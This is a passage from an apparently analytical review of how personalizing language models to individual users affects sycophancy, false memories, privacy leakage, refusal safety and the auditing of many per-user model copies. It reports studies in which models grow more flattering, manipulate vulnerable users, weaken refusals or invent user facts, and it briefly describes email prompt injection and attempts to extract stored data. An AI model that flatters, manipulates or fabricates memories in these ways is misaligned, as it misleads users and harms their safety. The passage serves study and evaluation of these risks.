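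Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement and found a much smaller effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. It rose in every model, by as little as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Both tests relied mainly on synthetic users or conversations, but real histories can have the same effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from each of 38 people and turned them into memory profiles. With these profiles, overly agreeable personal advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly.

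Stored memories can also weaken refusals. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that assistants with harmless stored memories carried out more harmful requests in most categories than assistants without memory. Safety fell more in systems that stored detailed episodes than in one that kept abstract summaries. Maya's notes alone could therefore make her assistant less safe, so a provider can't avoid these problems just by leaving the weights unchanged.

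### What changing the weights adds

Training preferences into a model's weights could make these effects last longer than putting them in a prompt. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, the increase in inappropriate agreement fell from 7.0 to 2.4 points when 32,000 tokens of science and coding questions separated the profile from the test question. An adapter's influence shouldn't fade this way, though this is inferred from how adapters work rather than measured. But a provider may put the profile back near each new question, which would make the prompt's effect last longer.

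Experiments have shown that training can make a model sycophantic even without a user profile. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that training for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. But the researchers deliberately chose warm answers for the training, so the result doesn't show how sycophantic a copy would become if it were trained on one person's ratings.

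A change in the weights is also harder for the user to see and correct. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a user's profile, 94.8% of the sycophantic answers switched to the opposite side. This identifies the line that caused the problem, which Maya could then edit. Wang and colleagues also had models first consider whether the question required the user's information. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's sycophancy score, where higher means less sycophantic, from 20 to 48, still far below its 99.5 without user information. With an adapter, there is no line to edit, and the model can't read its weights the way it reads text in the prompt. The provider could switch the adapter off to confirm that it caused the flattery, but this wouldn't show which of Maya's ratings were responsible.

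The most distinctive risk of preference updates is a feedback loop with a single rater. Maya rewards an agreeable answer, her copy becomes more agreeable, and her next ratings come from conversations with that more agreeable copy, with no one else's ratings to counteract the change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports learning from individuals but warns that a system could gradually shift their preferences toward its own goals. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) presents a similar process as a hypothesis to test, in which flattery encourages people to reveal more about themselves, making them easier to manipulate.

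The evidence covers parts of this loop. Williams and colleagues showed that repeated training on ratings can make a chatbot more manipulative, but their simulated users' tastes didn't change over time. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people considered controversial topics, and most did so in conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot moved toward the person's position, especially when it had personal information, while people's opinions barely changed. But the study tested single conversations, so it can't show what happens over a year, and the chatbot's weights stayed the same.

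A personal loop may also have too little data to become strong. Meta's users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. At that rate, Maya would give about four hearts a year if she made ten requests a day. Cai and colleagues argue that training personal parameters from scratch on such sparse feedback leads to overfitting, so her copy might learn little beyond saying goodbye warmly. The provider could ask her for more ratings or use a reward model to estimate the missing ones. But Cai and colleagues' personal reward models start from scoring functions and weights learned from many users, so with few ratings from Maya, a copy trained on such a model's scores might mostly learn what users in general like. That would weaken the single-rater loop, but the general bias against refusals that Han and colleagues found would remain.

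## What changes when facts about a user are written into the weights?

Storing facts about a user in an adapter has two side effects that a written note doesn't have. The adapter changes the model's output on text unrelated to the user, and the copy often claims to remember things the user never told it. Most of the evidence comes from invented users and small models, and the two main experiments didn't test whether the copies still refused harmful requests.

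### Why a LoRA has no address

Suppose that a provider wants Maya's copy to complete "My cardiologist is Dr." with "Vasquez". When the model reads that phrase, each layer receives a list of numbers, x_fact. Ordinary training changes the layer's weight matrix W by a small multiple of

g · x_factᵀ

where g is the direction in which the layer's output must move to make "Vasquez" more likely. For any other input x, the same step moves the output by that multiple of

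g · (x_fact · x)

The dot product x_fact · x measures how much the two inputs overlap. It is zero only if they have no direction in common, which is rare because a model uses many of the same directions for all English text. If an unrelated sentence overlaps with the phrase 30% as much as the phrase overlaps with itself, it gets 30% of the push toward "Vasquez". A LoRA restricts the change to BA, but BA still acts on every input. Training on other text could train the adapter to cancel these side effects, but training only on Maya's facts does not.

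Li measured the side effects on a small, 1.22-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Li trained a rank-64 adapter for each of 20 invented users, with 34 facts per user, and then measured bits per byte on unrelated text. Bits per byte is the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions. It rose by an average of 1.784, from about 0.73, so the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next byte fell from about 60% to 18%.

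The loss rose for every user, by 0.44 to 3.74. One of Li's captions gives the number of copies that got worse as 17 of 20, but that figure matches the number that got worse at indirect questions about the user.

The 1.784 figure is a poor guide to what a well-tuned adapter would do. A copy this badly damaged would be useless as an assistant, so the training was probably harsher than a provider would choose. Li attributes the damage to the way a LoRA stores facts rather than to the settings, but didn't try gentler settings for the personal adapters. In a separate test, rank 8 was enough for perfect recall of 100 facts. An adapter shared by all users raised the loss by 0.386 at rank 16 and about 2.7 times as much at rank 64.

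A weight change that affects a model's predictions on all text doesn't necessarily make them worse. The adapters that Wigbels and colleagues trained on search histories also improved predictions on other people's pages.

Personal adapters harm stronger models' answers much less often. Li trained such adapters on four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked indirect questions, such as where Maya should go for a heart check-up while she visits her daughter. Between 0% and 20% of users' copies answered these worse than the model without an adapter, compared with 85% on the small model. Average accuracy rose by 9 to 22 percentage points. But the experiment tested only questions about the user, so it doesn't show how much the adapters changed the models' other behaviour.

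### Storing facts in a table

Li proposes to keep each fact in a place that the model reads only when it needs that fact. The proposal builds on Engram, a model design connected with the Chinese company DeepSeek (and not the startup that trains adapters for teams). An Engram model is an ordinary language model with a large table of numbers attached to a few of its layers. In simplified form, it uses the table as follows:

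1. The model takes the last two or three tokens it has read. Fixed formulas called hash functions turn them into about 16 row numbers. The same words always lead to the same rows.
2. It reads those rows as a list of numbers e and computes a gate α between 0 and 1, which depends on how well e fits the model's current activations h.
3. It adds the result to the activations: h′ = h + α · W_V e, where W_V is a matrix that all users share.

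To store the name of Maya's cardiologist, Li finds the rows for the end of "My cardiologist is Dr." and adjusts only those until the model's next word is "Vasquez". The model reads those rows only when the text leads to them. In a test with 16 facts, the gate rose from about 0.02 to 0.99 at the trigger phrase, and the model's activations at every other position in the sentence stayed exactly the same. When Li stored the 20 users' facts this way, the loss on unrelated text changed by 0.00005 bits per byte.

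The table matches words very literally. After Li stored a fact under "My favorite spice is", the model ranked the correct answer only about 1,400th among possible next words when given the prompt "I love the spice". Storing the fact under every expected phrasing helps, but someone has to think of those phrasings.

The table also can't combine facts. Li stored pairs such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex" and asked where the doctor works. The model answered correctly 90.6% of the time when the question ended in the same words as the second fact, and 12.9% of the time when it didn't.

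Li therefore adds one LoRA, shared by all users, that teaches the model to reason with stored facts. With it, the small model answered 44% of indirect questions, compared with 6% with personal LoRAs. That ratio fell from 7.4 to 2.8 after Li trained the model to answer questions, so it might fall further on a good commercial assistant. The shared LoRA raises the loss on unrelated text by 0.386, but it is the same for every user, so a provider could test it once.

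Sharing one table among many users fails when they phrase things alike, although Li argues that their facts land in different rows. "I am allergic to" leads to the same rows for Maya and her neighbour, and whichever fact the provider writes last replaces the other. When Li loaded 100 users' rows into the table together, 46% of test questions about one user brought up another user's fact. The rate fell to 6.1% (7 of 114 questions) with the server Li recommends, which loads one user's rows for each request and removes them afterwards. Li attributes the remaining cases to coincidences, such as two people liking the same spice. A bug that left Maya's rows in place could still reveal her allergies to the next user.

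A provider can't add such a table to an existing assistant, because the model has to learn to use it during its original training. Li trained four small models for these experiments because nobody had released an Engram model. Li also proposed the table, and a comparison with carefully tuned adapters might favor it less strongly.

### False memories

In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) tested for false memories with 50 invented users. For each user, Deng trained a rank-128 adapter on Qwen3-4B with 20 passes through about 12 questions and answers about the user's life. Each copy then answered six questions about facts in the user's history and six about plausible facts that weren't there, such as whether the user had ever mentioned a peanut allergy.

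For comparison, a retrieval system searched the same histories. Its prompt included an instruction to say "no, we have not discussed that" if the search found nothing relevant. Deng also tested the adapters with a similar instruction.

| System | Correct on facts in the history | Correct on absent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, no history | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Personal LoRA | 56.3% or 73.7% | 8.7% |
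| Personal LoRA, told to decline if unsure | 42.0% or 70.7% | 53.3% |
| Retrieval, told to decline if nothing is relevant | 35.3% | 99.0% |

Two cells have two values because the paper's main results table gives higher figures than its introduction and appendix. The lower figures are more credible, since Deng's comparison with a second model uses 56.3% and a later experiment starts from 42.0%. Personal LoRAs recall more than retrieval on either set of figures. But the instruction to decline reduces recall by 14 points on the lower figures and only 3 on the higher ones.

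The unmodified model scored 9.7% without any history, so the adapters' 8.7% doesn't reflect an ability lost in training. A fairer comparison is between the two systems that were told to decline, where retrieval still leads by 45.7 points. Deng didn't give the unmodified model the same instruction, so it's unclear how much of that gap the adapters cause. Retrieval also failed on about 65% of the facts that were in the history, so part of its 99.0% may reflect a tendency to decline too often.

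Deng attributes the false memories to training data that contained only true facts and no examples of declining to answer. Fang and colleagues' results support this: adding such examples removed most of the errors, though about one answer in eight was still wrong. False memories are therefore more a fault of the usual training recipe than an unavoidable result of storing facts in weights.

Deng repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the problem was worse. The adapters were correct on 3.0% of questions about absent facts, while retrieval was correct on 96.7%. Telling the adapters to decline raised their score only to 17.7%. Deng suspects that Llama's heavier training on human feedback is responsible but says the two models differ in too many other ways to tell.

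Storing a user in weights had one clear benefit on Qwen. In a separate test on stories by 50 real authors, personal adapters gave each token of an author's unseen text a probability about 51% higher than retrieval did. Llama did not show this advantage but still had the false memories.

Deng also looked for the part of the adapter that produces false memories. The largest weight changes were in the query matrices of the last 15 of Qwen's 36 layers. (Query matrices help determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point.) Setting the adapter's changes there to zero had opposite effects on the two kinds of question:

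- Accuracy on absent facts rose from 40.3% to 73.3%.
- Accuracy on facts in the history fell from 42.0% to 22.3%.

Doing the same to 15 earlier layers changed neither figure by more than 3 points. Zeroing another set of matrices in the late layers had more than half as large an effect, so the query matrices aren't the only ones involved.

Deng concludes that the same weights produce both recall and invention. That may be true, but another possible explanation is that removing part of an adapter removes part of what it learned, and a copy that retains less may decline more often when told to. The starting point of 40.3% is also puzzling, because it matches neither the 8.7% nor the 53.3% that Deng reports for these adapters elsewhere.

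### An invented or missed allergy

Suppose 1,000 users ask their assistants whether they have ever mentioned a penicillin allergy, and 50 of them have. Suppose also that Deng's error rates, with the lower recall figures, apply here, and that whenever an assistant is wrong about a user who never mentioned the allergy, it says they did.

| System | Allergies invented (950 users without one on record) | Allergies missed (50 users with one on record) |
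|---|---|---|
| Personal LoRA | 867 | 22 |
| Personal LoRA, told to decline if unsure | 444 | 29 |
| Retrieval, told to decline if nothing is relevant | 10 | 32 |

The personal LoRAs would confirm 895 allergies, of which only 28 (3%) would be real. An invented allergy could lead someone to turn down the most suitable antibiotic. A missed allergy could kill, and retrieval misses slightly more of them than the LoRAs do. Telling the LoRAs to decline roughly halves the invented allergies but adds seven missed ones, which a provider would count as a large improvement if it looked only at total errors.

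Deng's questions covered all kinds of facts about invented people, so the numbers for allergies could be very different. But the example shows why an assistant's memory needs separate tests for the two errors. For a fact as important as an allergy, the obvious safeguard is a line in the user's notes that the model reads every time.

Li's table alone wouldn't solve the problem. If Maya asks whether she can take amoxicillin, the assistant has to connect her allergy with the fact that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. Her question also doesn't contain the phrase the provider stored the allergy under.

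### Effects on instructions and refusals

Deng also trained adapters on real product reviews by 50 LaMP users, and these copies became worse at following a simple instruction. They had to predict a user's rating of a new product as a single digit from 1 to 5. They got 31.5% right, whereas always answering 5 would have scored 59.5%. Of the 200 answers, 41 weren't a single digit. Most of these gave the rating in another form, such as "4/5", but in about 8% of all answers the copy carried on writing a review instead of rating the product.

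Deng then masked the output so that the model could produce only the digits 1 to 5, and reports that accuracy rose to 100%. The paper concludes that the copies knew the ratings all along and had only stopped following the format. This doesn't add up. A mask should leave an answer that is already a single digit unchanged, and only 63 of the 200 answers were correct. Even if the mask had fixed all 41 badly formatted answers, accuracy would have been at most

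(63 + 41) / 200 = 52%

It is also hard to believe that a handful of old reviews could perfectly predict how someone will rate a new product. On a second set of rating questions, the masked copies scored only 60.0%, about the same as always answering 5. It seems more likely that the perfect score came from correct answers leaking into the test or from a scoring error. The loss of format is still believable, and it resembles what Wigbels and colleagues saw in adapters trained on search histories.

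Neither Li nor Deng tested refusal, so their results don't show whether storing facts makes a copy more willing to help with harmful requests. It might, because a LoRA's correction applies to harmful requests as well as to other text, and a copy that ignores one instruction may ignore others. But a user's facts make a very small dataset, and 100 harmless examples weakened safety in only some of the adapted models that Guo and colleagues tested. Deng used far fewer examples but repeated them 20 times, and it's unclear whether the small number or the repetition matters more. Running an ordinary refusal test on the same copies would be an easy way to check whether they have become less safe.

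### How much an adapter can hold

An adapter trained on too many facts starts to get them wrong. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters with ranks from 2 to 1,024 on invented phone-book entries and on deliberately false statements, such as that Paris is in Italy. The datasets had between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens. Every rank had a limit. Higher ranks stored more in total, but low ranks stored the most per parameter.

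This suggests giving Maya several small adapters instead of one large one. With 64,000 tokens of phone-book entries, one large adapter exceeded its capacity, while several small ones with the same total size stayed accurate. But that result assumed the system always picked the right adapter for each question. When Back and colleagues used ordinary text search to pick the adapter in a test on scientific papers, accuracy could fall below that of a single adapter holding everything.

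A year of Maya's conversations could easily exceed 64,000 tokens. Conversations are more predictable than phone numbers, and few of them contain anything worth keeping, so the limit for her would be higher. The form of the training text also matters a lot. When Back and colleagues turned papers into questions and answers before training, a judge model's score for Llama-3.1-8B's answers rose from 3.19 to 5.89. Adding summaries and rewritten versions raised it to 6.82. A provider would probably do the same with Maya's chats, and any mistakes by the rewriting model would then end up in her adapter.

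*How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an adapter exactly reproduced the full number attached to a name after standard training.

| Rank | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 8 | 28.0% | 55.5% |
| 16 | 37.8% | 84.8% |
| 64 | 59.3% | 100.0% |

They also found that the improvement in average loss, ΔL, closely follows a power law:

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

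Here r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text to memorize, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the model and the data. The improvement grows with rank and shrinks as the text gets longer. A provider could use such a formula to choose a rank for each user, but not to find out which facts an adapter has got wrong.

Average loss can be very low even when an important detail is wrong. If the model always picks the most probable token, it is certain to reproduce a token whose probability is above 0.5, because no other token can then have a higher one. Below 0.5, another token may win. Suppose that Maya's adapter has memorized a 100-token note about her medication almost perfectly, but gives the correct dose a probability of only 0.1. The average loss is

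−ln(0.1) / 100 ≈ 0.023

which looks like near-perfect memory, yet the copy may state the wrong dose. Xu and colleagues found that such weak spots were few and often stayed weak as the rank increased. A training method that concentrates on them raised Llama's exact recall at rank 64 from 59.3% to 100%. A provider that stores doses or phone numbers in weights would therefore need to check each one individually, which requires keeping the original text.

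### Getting the facts back out

A copy that recalls Maya's facts for her will also recall them for anyone else who can question it. At rank 64, Qwen's adapter gave the correct number for every name when the tester supplied only that name. Xu and colleagues list login details and software licence keys among things that require exact recall. If Maya's password were in her adapter, anyone who picked up her unlocked phone could ask for it.

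These experiments measured recall under cooperative conditions, with questions that closely matched the training data. They don't show how much an attacker could recover without knowing what to ask. False memories would also hinder an attacker, who could learn very little from a "yes" if the copy wrongly confirms most things that Maya never mentioned.

An attacker who had the adapter file could probably get around this with a form of membership inference, by comparing the probability of an answer with and without the adapter. The adapter should usually raise the probability of a fact from the training data much more than that of a guess. Neither Deng nor Xu and colleagues tried this attack, so we don't know how well it would work on a personal adapter.

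Li's table would make individual facts easier to delete because each has its own rows, though facts with similar wording may share some. But the formulas that turn words into row numbers are the same for all users, so someone who stole Maya's rows could work out which rows belong to "I am allergic to", check whether her file contains them, and load them into the shared model to find out what she is allergic to.

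## Can adapting to one user make a model safer?

An answer that is safe for most people can be dangerous for a particular user. Amoxicillin is a common treatment for a bacterial sinus infection, but it could kill a user who is allergic to penicillin. A model with information about its user can avoid such mistakes. Experiments have shown this when the information is in the prompt. So far, only arguments support the claim that training a model on one person has the same benefit.

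### What a model gains from knowing the user

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios in seven areas where bad advice can do serious harm, including health, money and relationships. Each scenario pairs a question with a profile of the person asking, with up to ten attributes such as age, profession, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotion. In one, an anxious 23-year-old asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Half of the scenarios come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic.

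Six models answered the questions with and without the profile. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's circumstances. The safety score is the average of these three ratings. In a sample of 350 cases, GPT-4o's scores correlated closely with those of human raters (0.92).

With the profiles, the average score rose from 2.79 to 4.00, which Wu and colleagues report as a 43.2% improvement. Percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1, but the gain was 1.21 points out of a possible 2.21.

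Some of this gain comes from how the responses were scored. GPT-4o was given the full profile even when the tested model was not, so a model could lose points for ignoring a history of self-harm that wasn't in its prompt. Empathy and suitability are also closer to good advice than to safety in the usual sense. The benchmark doesn't test whether a profile makes a model more willing to carry out harmful requests or to flatter the user, and other experiments with profiles and memories found both effects. The same profile could therefore make Maya's assistant more careful about her health but less willing to contradict her.

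When Wu and colleagues gave the models only one user attribute at a time, information about the user's emotional state and mental health helped most. This is also some of the information people are least likely to want a company to store.

Providers often won't have this information, so Wu and colleagues also developed RAISE, a method for asking users for it. Before any user arrives, a search program tries different sequences of questions about the user on sample scenarios and saves the ones that led to the safest answers. When a user writes, the system looks up similar scenarios and asks its questions in the saved order. After each reply, the model judges whether it has enough information to answer safely.

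| Method | Average safety score |
|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 2.86 |
| Ask until the model judges that it knows enough | 3.56 |
| Ask in the saved order as well | 3.77 |

The full method needed an average of only 2.7 questions per user. Most of the benefit came from asking any questions at all, but the gain varied a lot between models. QwQ-32B's score rose from 3.13 to 4.55, while the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model rose from 2.64 to 3.07. RAISE treats all questions as equally burdensome, but a real user may find it much harder to tell a chatbot about self-harm than about their job.

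None of this changed the model's weights. An adapter could in principle supply the same facts about a user, though Deng's adapters often left facts out or made them up. Training on a user's ratings differs even more from what Wu and colleagues tested. A profile adds the information that a user is vulnerable and doesn't alter the model's trained caution with vulnerable people. Training on that user's ratings can change how the model treats the user, and the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained used signs of vulnerability to select which users to manipulate.

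### A model that serves one person

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026) proposes training a model on one person, the "principal", so thoroughly that it shares their values and preferences. Branwen is an independent writer who has founded a startup to build such models. Each new email, note or conversation would adjust the weights so that the model predicts the principal better. When the model is unsure what the principal wants, it would ask and then train on the answer. Branwen would mix in a small share of older data, perhaps 5%, to preserve the model's general abilities.

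Branwen argues that a model fine-tuned for one user would be more trustworthy because it has only that person to serve. The company behind an ordinary assistant may want to sell advertising or keep people subscribed. Those motives are a fair worry, but personal weights don't remove it, since whoever controls the training can still add other goals. Branwen therefore also wants the models to run on tamper-proof servers with encrypted connections.

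Branwen also speculates that the model would be harder to turn against its user. Ordinary assistants follow instructions from many people, so an instruction hidden in an email can sometimes get them to send out private files. Maya's guardian angel would have learned that she doesn't email her passwords to strangers, and would treat the hidden instruction as she treats a phishing message.

Adapting a model to one user could plausibly protect against crude attacks. But Maya might well send her medical records in response to a forged request from her cardiologist, and a model that predicts her accurately might do the same. In Branwen's own example, his great-aunt no longer trusts herself to recognize phone scams, so her daughter screens her calls. The daughter can protect her because she judges the calls differently, whereas a faithful imitation of the great-aunt might fall for the same scams.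 Branwen wants a guardian angel to do what its principal would do, only better. But when it catches scams the principal would miss, the protection comes from the base model's abilities, not from its resemblance to the principal.

Nobody has tested these claims experimentally yet. Branwen's planned prototype would train a model of under 100 billion parameters on about 1 GB of his own writing to predict his recent comments. Success would show that the model imitates him well, but not that it resists attacks. Like Wigbels and colleagues' adapters, the model might also stop following instructions, although the older data Branwen wants to mix in could prevent this.

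The argument is weakest for a user who wants to harm others. A fraudster's guardian angel (GA) would learn to help with fraud, and the more faithful it was, the better it would help. Branwen accepts this openly, writing that "the principal's ethics are not the GA-developer's problem". One could reply that fraudsters can already use open models, and that everyone else needs protection from fraud. That may justify building guardian angels for honest people, but it doesn't justify a provider training and running one for a fraudster.

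According to Branwen, people could trust a model that fully captured their personality and values as much as they trust themselves, but someone in a manic episode has good reason not to trust themselves. If Maya became manic and wrote for three weeks about putting her savings into a friend's nightclub, continual training would teach her copy that this is what she wants. The main safeguard, asking her before acting, would rely on judgment impaired by her illness.

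Branwen accepts drift in a model's values if it is too slow to matter within a lifetime, but an episode like this could change a copy within weeks. While she is well, Maya could agree that the provider should pause training and restore an older copy if certain warning signs appear. This would fit Branwen's rule that any guidance must come from the principal. Someone would also have to recognize the signs, perhaps while Maya insisted that she was fine.

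### Who sets the limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose dividing these decisions among the law, the provider and the user:

| Who decides | What they decide about |
|---|---|
| The law | Content that no user may have, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide |
| The provider | Legal but disputed behaviour, such as "anti-woke" jokes or far-left and far-right values |
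| The user | Matters with little risk to others, such as reading level, style and what the model remembers |

Providers set limits within the law, and users can't override those limits. Two providers may reasonably choose different limits. This scheme would rule out a guardian angel that helps its user commit fraud, because fraud is illegal.

Harm that users do to themselves is harder to classify. Kirk and colleagues mention John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they like unless they harm others. Under that principle, the choice of a dangerous diet or a reckless investment would be the user's. The law rarely forbids advice on either, so in practice the provider has to decide whether the model should give it.

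OpenAI draws similar lines in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, the company reorganized it around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the order of authority largely unchanged. OpenAI sets the highest, "root-level" rules, which developers and users can't override. Developers direct their own applications within those rules. Users can override user-level principles explicitly, and they can override guidelines just by implying a preference. The update removed most of the detailed rules on style. Style should now depend more on what users like, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

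Principles can move from one level to another. For example, Mowshowitz notes that the principle on controlling and communicating the side effects of a model's actions moved from root level to user level.

The Spec favours advice over control on choices that mainly affect the user. If Maya is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she would eventually want as her decision. A new section applies the same caution to memories and past conversations. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use them to adapt its answers without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully meet these goals yet.

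Personal weights fit poorly into this hierarchy. If Maya types "ignore your safety rules", the model can recognize that the instruction comes from a user and give it less authority than a root-level rule. A training step on her ratings isn't marked as coming from a user. It changes the weights directly, including those that make the model put OpenAI's rules above hers. Her copy could therefore follow a root-level rule less reliably even if she never asks to override it.

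### When a different answer is the safer one

The limits on what a model may do are partly the same for everyone, but the safest answer within those limits often depends on who is asking. *Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey by Luo, Han and colleagues (June 2026), criticizes researchers for evaluating safety as "user-invariant rather than relational", meaning that they apply one standard to all users. One of its examples is dosage advice, which may be appropriate for one person and dangerous for another. The survey bases its criticism partly on Wu and colleagues' 43.2% figure, so it adds little independent evidence of how large the problem is.

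Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 people ask for a strict diet plan and 20 of them have an eating disorder. A shared model that applies one standard to everyone can either give them all the plan, which endangers 20 people, or refuse them all, which denies 980 people a reasonable request. Now suppose that a personalized assistant recognizes 90% of the people with an eating disorder and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Even with these errors, it would give the plan to 2 people who shouldn't have it, compared with 20 if everyone received it, and refuse 49 people who should have it, compared with 980 if everyone were refused.

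A provider can apply such a standard without changing the model. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a separate system that builds a profile from the user's chat history and scores each request's risk for that user from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, the system allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses but offers an alternative, or refuses outright. The criteria stay outside the model's weights, so a tester could change a profile and see how the decision changes. But a user could falsely claim to be a nurse to get a more permissive answer.

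Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a copy that starts giving them has become less safe. But the refusal test SORRY-Bench covers unqualified medical advice as well as terrorism. A higher compliance rate is clearly bad for terrorism, while a more detailed medical answer could help a pharmacist but endanger someone who is thinking of an overdose.

A copy can therefore differ from the base model without being faulty, and it can be unsafe even if it behaves exactly like the base model. If Maya's copy stops suggesting amoxicillin for a sinus infection, a tester who doesn't know about her allergy may see only that it no longer recommends a standard treatment. The same tester will find nothing wrong if the copy keeps suggesting amoxicillin as the base model does.

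## Is drift across many copies harder to audit than drift in one model?

The difficulty depends on what the auditor wants to know. Estimating how safe the copies are on average takes little more work than testing one model. Finding the few least safe copies among many is much harder, and the best published tools would miss many of them. Checking one user's copy is an ordinary test of a single model, but the provider would have to repeat it for every user after every update.

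The figures for a million users below are worked illustrations, since published audits cover ordinary fine-tuned models and not fleets of personal copies.

### Averages hide the worst copies

Suppose that the copies in a fleet carry out 5% of harmful requests on average. To estimate this figure to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 answers

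The most efficient design is to pick 1,825 copies at random and send each one random prompt. The same number is enough for a fleet of a hundred thousand copies or a million. But one answer is useless for judging the copy that gave it. If 1,000 copies in a million each carried out 80% of the harmful requests they received and the rest carried out 5%, the average would rise by only 0.075 percentage points, far too little for this test to detect.

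Public fine-tunes show how far a single model can be from the average. *Safety Direction Adapter* compared models derived from Llama-3.2-1B with Meta's instruction-trained version. Their safety scores were 4.9 points lower on average, but this average includes the original Llama without instruction training. The seven actual fine-tunes scored 3.1 points lower on average, though one gained 6.2 points and another lost 14.2. A single score can also hide differences between types of request. One model lost 2 points on general safety but became 16 points safer on requests for help with cyberattacks. The comparison deliberately included some unsafe models, so an ordinary set of per-user copies might vary less.

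### Testing every copy

Suppose a provider sends Maya's copy 500 harmful prompts and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.6%. The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that the copy fails on less than about 0.6% of such prompts. The result doesn't cover other kinds of failure, such as flattery that builds up over a long conversation.

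Testing a million copies this way takes 500 million answers, and the provider has to repeat the tests after each update. The provider can probably afford the computing power. If an answer averages 200 tokens, 500 answers take about 96 seconds at the speed Punica reached on one GPU. Testing every copy weekly would therefore occupy about 160 GPUs, plus those needed to judge the answers. Retraining every adapter weekly at OPPU's rate would occupy nearly 2,000. However, a provider that generates adapters with a hypernetwork could easily use more computing power to test copies than to make them. If Maya makes ten requests a day, the weekly tests would also use her copy about seven times as much as she does.

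A rule that allows no failures would reject many good copies. A copy that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a 39% chance of failing at least once in a 500-prompt test. If the provider allows some failures, chance can still make some copies look worse than others. If each of a million copies carried out exactly 5% of harmful requests and was tested with 440 prompts, the worst score would be about 11%. The provider should therefore retest the worst-scoring copies with new prompts before withdrawing them, since they may be no worse than the rest.

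Chance affects real test results too. Fraser and colleagues ran the same test five times without changing the models between runs, and scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models. Always selecting the most probable next token removes this variation. But their Llama models gave fewer harmful answers on average with that setting than with normal random sampling, so a repeatable test could make copies look safer than they are in use.

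### Sampling and screening

If 0.1% of the copies, or 1,000 in a million, are unsafe and a test always detects them, the chance that a random sample of n copies contains no unsafe copies is 0.999ⁿ. The auditor must test about 2,995 copies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Such a sample would contain three unsafe copies on average. Finding them could show the provider that something is wrong with its training method, but about 997 users would still have unsafe copies, and nobody would know which ones. Even if the sample contained no unsafe copies, the fleet could still contain almost 1,000.

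To find them all, the provider has to screen everyone, and then false alarms become the main problem. Suppose that a test catches 99% of unsafe copies and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones:

| | Copies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,000 | 990 |
| Safe | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,980 |

Only 9% of the flagged copies are unsafe. If the provider switched off every flagged copy, about ten users would lose a safe assistant for each unsafe copy removed.

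A second test of the same quality would cut the list to 980 unsafe copies and about 100 safe ones, but only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests misclassify a horror writer's style as a threat, that writer's copy will stay on the list.

### Deciding which copies to test

Stratified sampling divides the copies into groups by expected risk and tests some groups more heavily. Suppose the provider can identify 50,000 high-risk copies, perhaps because their users write violent fiction or their weights have changed a lot, and that 800 of the 1,000 unsafe copies are among them. A random sample of 186 from this group has a 95% chance of including an unsafe one. Screening the whole group with the same 99% test would flag 792 unsafe copies and 492 safe ones, so most flagged copies would be unsafe.

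The other 200 unsafe copies would be much harder to find. They are scattered among 950,000 copies, and the auditor would have to test about 14,200 of those copies for a 95% chance of finding an unsafe one. Sampling the low-risk group is still worthwhile, because otherwise the provider can't find out whether it has judged risk correctly.

A provider could set triggers for retesting a copy, such as a change of base model, a sudden drop in refusals or a large update to the weights. Measuring the size of a change takes little compute, but the provider should measure it from the last version that passed a test. If the threshold is a 5% change and Maya's adapter moves 2% in the same direction each week, no single update will trigger a test, even though the adapter will have moved 10% after five weeks. Size is also only a crude guide to behaviour, and the weights can be analysed in more detail with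 other methods.

### Stopping a test early

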